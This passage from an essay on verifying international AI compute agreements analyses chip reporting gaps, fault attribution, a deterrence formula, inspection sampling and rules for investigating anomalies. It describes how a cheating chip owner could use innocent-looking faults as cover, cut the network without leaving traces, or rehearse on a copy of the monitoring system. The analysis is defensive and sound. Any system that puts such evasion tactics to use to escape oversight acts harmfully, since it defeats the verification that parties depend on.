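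Software restarts can be much more common than hardware faults. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) counts 4,443 restarts without a GPU reset over 18 weeks on 918 GPUs, more than one per GPU each month. If every such restart caused a gap, honest gaps would be far more frequent than in the example, and none of them would have a matching reset in the chip's record. To approach the 83% figure, the chip would have to produce its reports independently of the software that runs the jobs, and something would have to store the reports during a network failure and resend them later.

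The failures are also concentrated in a few servers. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. The five incidents that Bidollahkhani and colleagues fully documented all came from two servers. A verifier could compare each chip with its own history, but an owner could then choose the least reliable machines for secret work.

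### Faults as an excuse

Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of telling deliberate evasion from a technical fault. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement, but an owner can cheat and blame the equipment if the verifier accepts every fault as an accident.

Operators can struggle to find the cause of an interruption even when they want to know it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced 21 of 26 stalled jobs to the infrastructure and five to users' own code. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 21 came from the infrastructure and 41 from users' code. At Meta, seven of 678 interruptions remained unexplained. If operators likewise failed to explain 1% of the 2,000 honest gaps in the example, about 20 would remain unexplained each month, compared with five gaps from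 tampered chips.

The records that might explain a discontinuity can be missing too. Bidollahkhani and colleagues matched 69 GPU incidents at their own computing centre but had so far obtained complete, aligned data for only 15. An owner's failure to produce full records is therefore weak evidence of guilt unless the rules required the owner to keep them.

The case for verification depends partly on the owner wanting to avoid detection. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, developed a model of adversaries who are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, define the deterrence factor as the minimum probability that honest parties will catch an attempt to cheat. A government that wants its rivals to keep to an agreement may fit this description, because exposure could end the agreement. To stay undetected,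 it has to evade every check each time it cheats.

In Cankaya's version of the argument, cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Deniable faults weaken this deterrent, because noticing an anomaly isn't the same as catching a cheat. The condition needs another factor:

d × a × C > G

Here d is the chance that the verifier notices an anomaly, a is the chance that it can then show that the owner caused it, C is the owner's loss if exposed, and G is the owner's expected gain from cheating. Suppose d is 0.5, C is 100 and G is 10. If the verifier could show that the owner caused every anomaly it noticed (a = 1), the owner's expected loss would be 50, which is more than the gain. If the owner could explain away 95% of those anomalies (a = 0.05), the expected loss would fall to 2.5, which is less than the gain.

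An agreed procedure for investigating anomalies can restore some of the deterrent by raising a. In this example, the verifier would have to establish the cause of just over a fifth of suspicious anomalies. Cankaya wants a procedure that always attributes an anomaly to either error or malice. That seems too ambitious, because many honest failures remain unexplained.

Better measurements can also rule out some excuses. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) examines checks that rerun an AI model and compare the results. Reruns normally produce small numerical differences, which a cheating owner can use as an excuse. If the owner reports the details needed to reproduce the result exactly, any difference is a failure. Similarly, a counter that keeps its exact value through a power cut would remove the innocent explanation for many jumps.

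Random inspection helps too, especially when the verifier uses gaps to decide where to look. Inspecting 200 of the 100,000 chips at random each month would give only a 2% chance of including one of the ten tampered ones. Choosing the 200 at random from the roughly 2,000 chips with gaps raises the chance to about 41%. Over a year, the chance of inspecting at least one tampered chip would exceed 99% if the owners kept cheating in the same way. The verifier should still inspect some chips with perfect records, or an owner could avoid inspection by forging an unbroken series of reports.

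All this assumes that inspectors can recognise a tampered chip. They may find a damaged enclosure or an altered circuit, but a host that only blocks the network cable leaves no trace on the chip. Cankaya adds that an attacker can practise in secret on a copy of the monitoring system and then use only the methods that worked reliably.

### Rules to settle in advance

Many of these disputes would be easier to resolve if the parties agreed beforehand on what an honest owner must do after a fault. Cankaya recommends testing the system before deployment to learn which false alarms it produces and why. The parties could then set a limit on unexplained faults per data centre and investigate any centre that exceeded it.

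**Reporting interval.** Frequent reports limit how long a chip can work unobserved, but they also create more opportunities for accidental gaps. If 100,000 chips reported hourly, they would send 72 million reports a month. If the network permanently lost one in 100,000 of these, 720 would be missing from this cause alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. For these projects, one report a day with reliable running totals might be enough.

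The verifier should sign a receipt for every report, and the owner should keep each report until the receipt arrives. Otherwise the owner could claim that the verifier lost a report, and nobody could prove who was at fault. In a stricter version, the chip would limit its functions if a receipt didn't arrive in time, but a network failure could then stop honest work.

**Signed shutdown notices.** Before planned maintenance, the chip could sign a final report with its counter values and expected return time. Its next report should then show one more boot and no unexplained work. That later report matters because the notice can't prove that the chip stayed off. Notices also wouldn't cover most interruptions. Host maintenance caused only 6% of the interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' list, and most of the others came from faults that left no time for a notice.

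The deadlines for restoring contact and for finding the cause should be separate. The median restart in the 18-week study took four minutes, but the error on Delta took 23 hours to clear, and some of Meta's investigations lasted several days. An agreement might allow one day to restore contact or report a hardware failure, and two weeks to supply records and an explanation. The owner should have to keep failed chips for inspection. At Karaj, inspectors waited more than ten weeks to see the damaged cameras, and by then Iran had moved them.

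A cloud provider's customer may commit a violation without the provider's knowledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that reporting duties could help distinguish this case from one in which the provider is involved. A provider that promptly reports a suspicious customer is less likely to be involved, while one that fails to report a customer it should have noticed may be complicit.

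A confirmed duplicate or regression should lead to an examination of the chip, because a sound counter can't produce either. A single gap should lead only to a request for the missing reports. If the owner can't supply them and the chip has no matching reset, the verifier could add the chip to the pool for random inspection. Unusual clusters of gaps deserve more attention than isolated ones, because large-scale training needs many chips. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, 200 gaps in a month would be normal at the 2% rate, but the owner should have to explain 600, for example by documenting a power failure.

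*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out further steps, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. The more disruptive steps need stronger evidence. Shutting down a cluster over one gap would almost always punish an honest owner. But if nobody acted on repeated ambiguous faults, a dishonest owner could split a large violation into many small ones.

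The parties could also make failure to cooperate a violation in itself. An owner who missed a deadline, scrapped a failed chip or turned inspectors away would then have broken the agreement, even if the verifier never learned what the chip had been doing.
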